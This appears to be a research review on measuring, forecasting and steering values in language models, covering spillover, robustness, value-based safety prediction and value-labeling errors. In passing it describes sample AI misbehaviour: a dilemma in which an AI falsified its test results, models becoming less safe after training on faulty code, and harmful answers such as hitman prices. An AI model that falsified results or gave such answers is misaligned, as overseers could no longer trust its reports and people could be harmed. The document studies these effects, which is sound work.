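G expresses a change in a score as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. Suppose a model starts with a score of 0.60 for consideration for third parties. If training on another value raises the score to 0.70, it has gained 0.10 of a possible 0.40, so G is 0.25. If training lowers the score to 0.45, it has lost 0.15 of a possible 0.60, so G is −0.25.

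Liu and colleagues calculated G for each pairing of 49 trained values with all 66 measured values. Spillover was substantial. In Qwen3-8B trained with DPO, the target value gained 0.33 on average, and the average size of the change in other values was 0.18.

The forecast uses only the model before training. The researchers find a direction for each value much as Abootorabi and colleagues did, but from answers that the model itself writes for and against the value. They then use the cosine similarity between two directions to predict how much training on one value will raise the other.

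Across all pairs of different values, the best activation-based similarity measure had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the spillover matrix, compared with 0.05 for similarity between written descriptions of the values. The highest possible correlation for any such measure was about 0.89, because similarity is symmetric, while spillover can be stronger in one direction. For example, training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty.

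### What a correlation of 0.45 allows

If both sets of numbers roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.45 means that, for two randomly chosen pairs of values, the pair with the more similar directions will also have the more positive spillover about 65% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a forecast from written descriptions about 52%.

On the same assumption, a developer could list 100 pairs of values and test only the 10 with the least similar directions. About three of those 10 would be among the 10 pairs with the worst spillover, compared with one if the developer chose at random. The other seven or so of the worst pairs would go untested. The forecast helps a developer decide what to test first, but it is too weak to justify skipping a test.

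The circle would probably predict spillover even less well. In Abootorabi and colleagues' base model, the similarity of directions found this way correlated with the circle at 0.46. If the circle predicts spillover only through those directions, its correlation with spillover would be about 0.2, which is 0.46 multiplied by the 0.45 correlation between direction similarity and spillover. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different values and models.

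Liu and colleagues' results also suggest a better method, measuring spillover in a small model and applying the result to a large one. Their matrices agreed closely across models trained in the same way, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 for DPO and 0.87 to 0.94 for supervised fine-tuning. At least for DPO, some of this agreement reflects shared training data, because every model learned from the same pairs. Correlations between the two training methods were only 0.58 to 0.69. Changing the method and its data therefore mattered more than changing the model, so a developer who runs a small trial should use the same method and data for the large model.

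In such a trial for power, developers would train a small model toward power and measure its benevolence, universalism and harmful compliance. The results would come before the large model is trained, which meets the first condition for a useful warning. The matrix does not include harmful compliance, so it is not known whether it transfers between models as well as value changes do.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether values in the same category have similar effects when a model trains on them. They included the 16 categories from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which draw partly on Schwartz's theory. Those categories matched the matrices 1.6 standard deviations better than random groups did, compared with 2.6 for categories based on activations. Human theories of value may therefore be informative about spillover in models, but this comparison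 tests only which values belong together, not which ones conflict.

### Do compatible values make a model more robust?

Developers usually train a model on several values at once. Liu and colleagues expected compatible values to hold up better under pressure, so they trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. They defined the coherence of a set as the average similarity between its value directions.

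In the robustness test, each model received a scenario, a reply presented as its own that violated one of its trained values, and a user message saying "Tell me more". A robust model returns to its trained values instead of continuing to violate them. The score counts only scenarios in which the model followed those values without the inserted reply, so following them more often does not in itself raise the score.

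Coherence calculated from activations had a correlation of 0.43 with robustness. When the researchers calculated coherence from written descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12 and not statistically significant. Two other measures of robustness correlated more strongly with activation-based coherence, at 0.58 and 0.62.

The researchers chose the 64 sets to cover a wide range of coherence. Sets that a developer would put together in practice probably differ less in coherence, which would make their robustness harder to predict.

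A model's values can also be robust without being safe. A model trained on power and achievement might have very coherent values and keep them under pressure, which would be a problem if those values made it exploitative. Adding benevolence to a power-trained model might make its values less coherent and both values easier to dislodge. Liu and colleagues did not test either combination.

### A forecast that pointed the wrong way

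*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also studies changes within one model, but predicts them from the training data. The researchers measured how far the data pointed along each value's direction and compared this with how the value changed. Most correlations were positive, but the researchers describe their results as somewhat inconclusive.

Activations were most useful for forecasting value changes when the training topic looked harmless. In one case, some of a model's safety-related values fell after it was trained on faulty code. A forecast based on the wording of the data missed this because the requests were ordinary programming tasks, while the forecast from activations correlated moderately with the changes.

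In another case, a model was forecast to become safer with training but became less safe. The researchers trained it with DPO on pairs of answers from a dataset meant to teach harmlessness. The forecast was based on the preferred answer in each pair being generally safer than the rejected one, but the preferred answers were still much less safe than what the model would have written without the training.

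A developer steering toward benevolence could make the same mistake. If the "benevolent" examples show less concern for people than the model already does, training on them could reduce the model's concern even though the forecast was for an increase.

### Predicting which of two models is safer

Indicators have had more success, at least for comparing models. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a set of values for language models. They gave 33 models 21 system prompts, 20 of which told the model to hold a particular value, and treated each of the 693 combinations as a separate respondent. They used software to score every respondent's answers on 123 values, then statistically grouped the values that tended to rise and fall together into five factors.

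To test whether the factors predict safety, Ye and colleagues used models with known scores on SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. They gave each model prompts from the benchmark and measured the values in its answers. A classifier turned these value scores into one number per model, *s*, by multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. The predicted chance that model A is safer than model B is:

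P(A is safer than B) = exp(*s*A) ÷ [exp(*s*A) + exp(*s*B)]

If the two numbers are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's number is higher by 1, it is about 73%.

The classifier identified the safer model in 87% of cases using the five factors, 81% using Schwartz's four groups, and 74% using his ten values. The standard deviations were 9 to 16 percentage points, so the differences are uncertain. The ten values should contain at least as much information as the four groups, so their lower accuracy probably means that the classifier had too few models to learn ten weights well, as the paper lists safety scores for only 17.

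The next table shows each factor's weight and its correlation with four of Schwartz's values. A positive weight means models scoring higher on the factor tended to be safer.

| Factor | Weight | Power | Achievement | Benevolence | Universalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 0.81 | −0.35 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Rule-following | 0.78 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.15 |
| Rationality | 0.77 | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
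| Risk-taking | −0.74 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Self-competence | −0.89 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Self-competence, which covers confidence, impact, recognition and achievement, had the most negative weight. It is close to Schwartz's achievement and nearly unrelated to power. In the Duisburg study, by contrast, achievement was almost unrelated to violence. Power also looks unsafe, because all five of its correlations are on the unsafe side, though they are small. The largest is with low social responsibility.

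Self-competence and social responsibility had a slightly positive correlation (0.16), so these results do not support a simple opposition between ambition and concern for others. The strongest negative correlation was between risk-taking and rule-following (−0.55).

The negative weight also does not mean that raising self-competence makes a model harmful. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a model toward the values found in answers people preferred, which were high in self-competence, social responsibility, rule-following and rationality, and low in risk-taking. This model scored slightly better on harmlessness (−1.26) than one trained toward a target expressed in Schwartz's values (−1.40). Self-competence may be a problem only when the other factors are weak.

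### How much the safety prediction adds

The classifier compares different models, not one model before and after steering, and it gives no rate of missed cases or false alarms. It also measures values in answers to safety prompts, so a refusal to help with a crime could raise both a model's rule-following score and its safety score. Relying on these answers fails the fourth condition, because the developer still has to collect answers to harmful requests. Measuring values only in answers to harmless questions would be a better test.

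Ye and colleagues found that, on average, a model's value scores on ordinary advice questions had a correlation of 0.87 with its value scores on safety prompts. Models whose values were more consistent across the two also tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.73.

That second figure depends on three models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, Vicuna-7B and Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which were both the least consistent and the least safe. Among the other 14, consistency and safety are almost uncorrelated in the published scores. A developer might therefore use inconsistency to spot a model with weak safety training, but it would not help them choose between two reasonably safe ones.

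How researchers measure values may matter more than which values they measure. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024), an earlier paper that introduced the scoring software, compared three measurement methods on the same kind of safety prediction. Questionnaires in which models rate themselves reached 56.7% accuracy, little better than chance. A test based on advice questions reached 67.8%, and scoring values in the models' free text reached 85.6%. Each figure is for the value system that worked best with that method.

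That paper also found that questionnaires gave almost entirely positive correlations between Schwartz's values across models, while free-text scores looked more like the circle. However, the software that scored the text is a language model trained on texts about values. The researchers suggest that it learned how values relate and applied this in its scoring. Some of the opposition between power and benevolence might therefore come from the scorer rather than the models it scored.

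### Models that prioritize care can be less safe

Chiu and colleagues proposed using an AI's values as an early warning system. They wrote 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI must choose between two actions that express different values. In one, another AI has falsified its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping dying patients. Each choice counts as a win for some values over others. The Elo system, used to rank chess players, converts these wins into a priority score for each of the 16 values.

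The models' stated priorities had little relation to the ones they showed in dilemmas. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th when asked directly but first in the dilemmas. The overall correlation between stated and revealed rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, which is another reason to distrust a questionnaire as an indicator.

Chiu and colleagues tested whether value priorities predict harm outside the dilemmas by comparing the priorities of 28 models with their scores on HarmBench, a test of misuse that includes cybercrime and biological weapons. A higher HarmBench score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that models that gave a value higher priority tended to be less safe.

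| Value | Correlation with HarmBench score |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
| Sustainability | −0.55 |

The other ten values had no significant correlation. About one of the 16 would be significant by chance, so six is more than chance would explain. But with only 28 models, the margin of error is wide. Even if the models were independent, the true correlation for care could be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.7, and they aren't fully independent because many come from the same families.

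Care is the closest of these values to Schwartz's benevolence, and sustainability overlaps with the concern for nature in his theory. A developer who treated low care as the warning sign would have expected the opposite result. The actual result resembles that of the Llama-2 experiment, in which models trained toward universalism helped more with deception. The negative result for learning is consistent with the fall in refusals after creativity training.

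One explanation is that the scores are relative. A model that ranks privacy and truthfulness higher has to rank other values lower, and care may be one of them. The negative correlation would then reflect the protective effect of privacy and truthfulness. A second explanation is that caring can be a reason to break rules. In the dilemmas, actions that expressed care were 1.69 times as likely to involve deception as other actions, and 1.98 times as likely to involve a privacy violation. This is weaker evidence than the HarmBench result, because the dilemmas often make care conflict with honesty or privacy by design, for example by making a lie the only way to protect someone.

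Like the five-factor test, this one compares different models. Models that prioritize care may come from companies that train less strictly against misuse. If so, raising care in a single model would not make it less safe.

### Value labels on harmful answers

Researchers have proposed judging safety from Schwartz's values since at least 2024. For *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2024) collected about 20,000 answers from language models, mostly to adversarial questions. They labeled whether each answer supports (+1), opposes (−1) or has no clear connection with (0) each of the ten values. GPT-4 labeled every answer with five different prompts, and people trained in psychology corrected the labels for the answers on which they differed most.

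A map of 500 answers showed a clear separation between safe and unsafe ones. Safe answers tended to support security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, while unsafe answers tended to oppose them. Yao and colleagues concluded that basic values could serve as an indicator of safety.

Achievement differed in that a harmful answer can score high on it simply because the model did the task it was given. An answer that gave prices in response to a question about how much hitmen cost received +1 for achievement and −1 for conformity and security. In an example of workplace manipulation, a model praised someone for agreeing to work through the weekend and offered efficiency tips. That answer also supported achievement while opposing security and self-direction.

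Benevolence does not appear in the labels for either harmful answer. A developer who counted only answers that oppose benevolence would have missed both.

The labels can also wrongly suggest that a model is harmful. When Yao and colleagues compared models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower than Llama-2 7B on security, conformity and benevolence. This was mainly because the GPT models tended to just refuse harmful requests, while Llama-2 also warned the user and suggested legal alternatives. A short refusal prevents the harm just as well, but it shows less concern for the user.

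These labels describe answers that a model has already given, so they can be used to explain harm but not to forecast it. The comparison between GPT and Llama-2 is again across models.

Yao and colleagues trained one model, Alpaca-7B, to support security, conformity, benevolence, universalism and achievement together. It became less harmful than a copy trained with a standard method on the same amount of data. Harm can therefore fall in a model trained toward achievement, but because the training promoted all five values at once, the experiment does not show what achievement or benevolence contributed.

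### When software confuses one value with another

Even a good indicator fails if the values are mislabeled. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) tested how well language models recognize the ten values in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 per value. The 20 models in the main analysis chose the right value 68% of the time and had it among their top three choices 89% of the time.

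The errors were uneven:

- **Universalism** was the hardest value to recognize. The models found it in only 47.5% of the texts that expressed it, and labeled another 29.5% as benevolence.
- **Benevolence** was the easiest, at 81.8%. The models mistook it for universalism only 2.9% of the time.
- **Achievement** fell between the two. Models often mistook it for self-direction, and one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, did so in 41% of cases.
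- **Power** appeared where it should not have. The models labeled security as power over four times as often as their general error patterns would predict, usually because they read protective control as domination.

These errors can make steering appear to change a value it did not affect. Suppose a model writes 100 texts that express universalism and 100 that express benevolence. At the error rates above, and ignoring other values, the software would count about 50 universalism texts and 111 benevolence texts. If steering then reduces the universalism texts to 60 and leaves benevolence unchanged, the software would count about 31 and 99, a false drop of about 12 benevolence texts.

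The confusion between security and power could also mislead a developer who steers a model toward protecting people. The developer might see the model's power score rise and wrongly conclude that the model has become domineering.

Combining power and achievement into a single self-enhancement score makes the measurement more accurate. The models' labels understated the total share of self-enhancement by only 0.14 percentage points, compared with 1.78 points for self-transcendence. But a combined score hides the difference between power and achievement, which earlier experiments suggest is important. Measuring values inside the model does not avoid this problem, since the probes that Liscio and colleagues tested ranked the strength of power and achievement poorly.

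Some of the errors reflect real ambiguity. Two people labeled each text independently and chose the same value only 62% of the time. The researchers also gave the models the names of the values without definitions, and allowed only one main value per text. Adding definitions might reduce the confusion. But the researchers kept only texts on which two labeling models had agreed, so ordinary conversations are probably harder to label.

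Error rates varied greatly between models. Gemma-4-26B labeled 86% of the texts correctly, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labeled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. A developer should therefore check a model's errors on texts that people have labeled before using it to monitor values, and should use the same model to measure values before and after steering.
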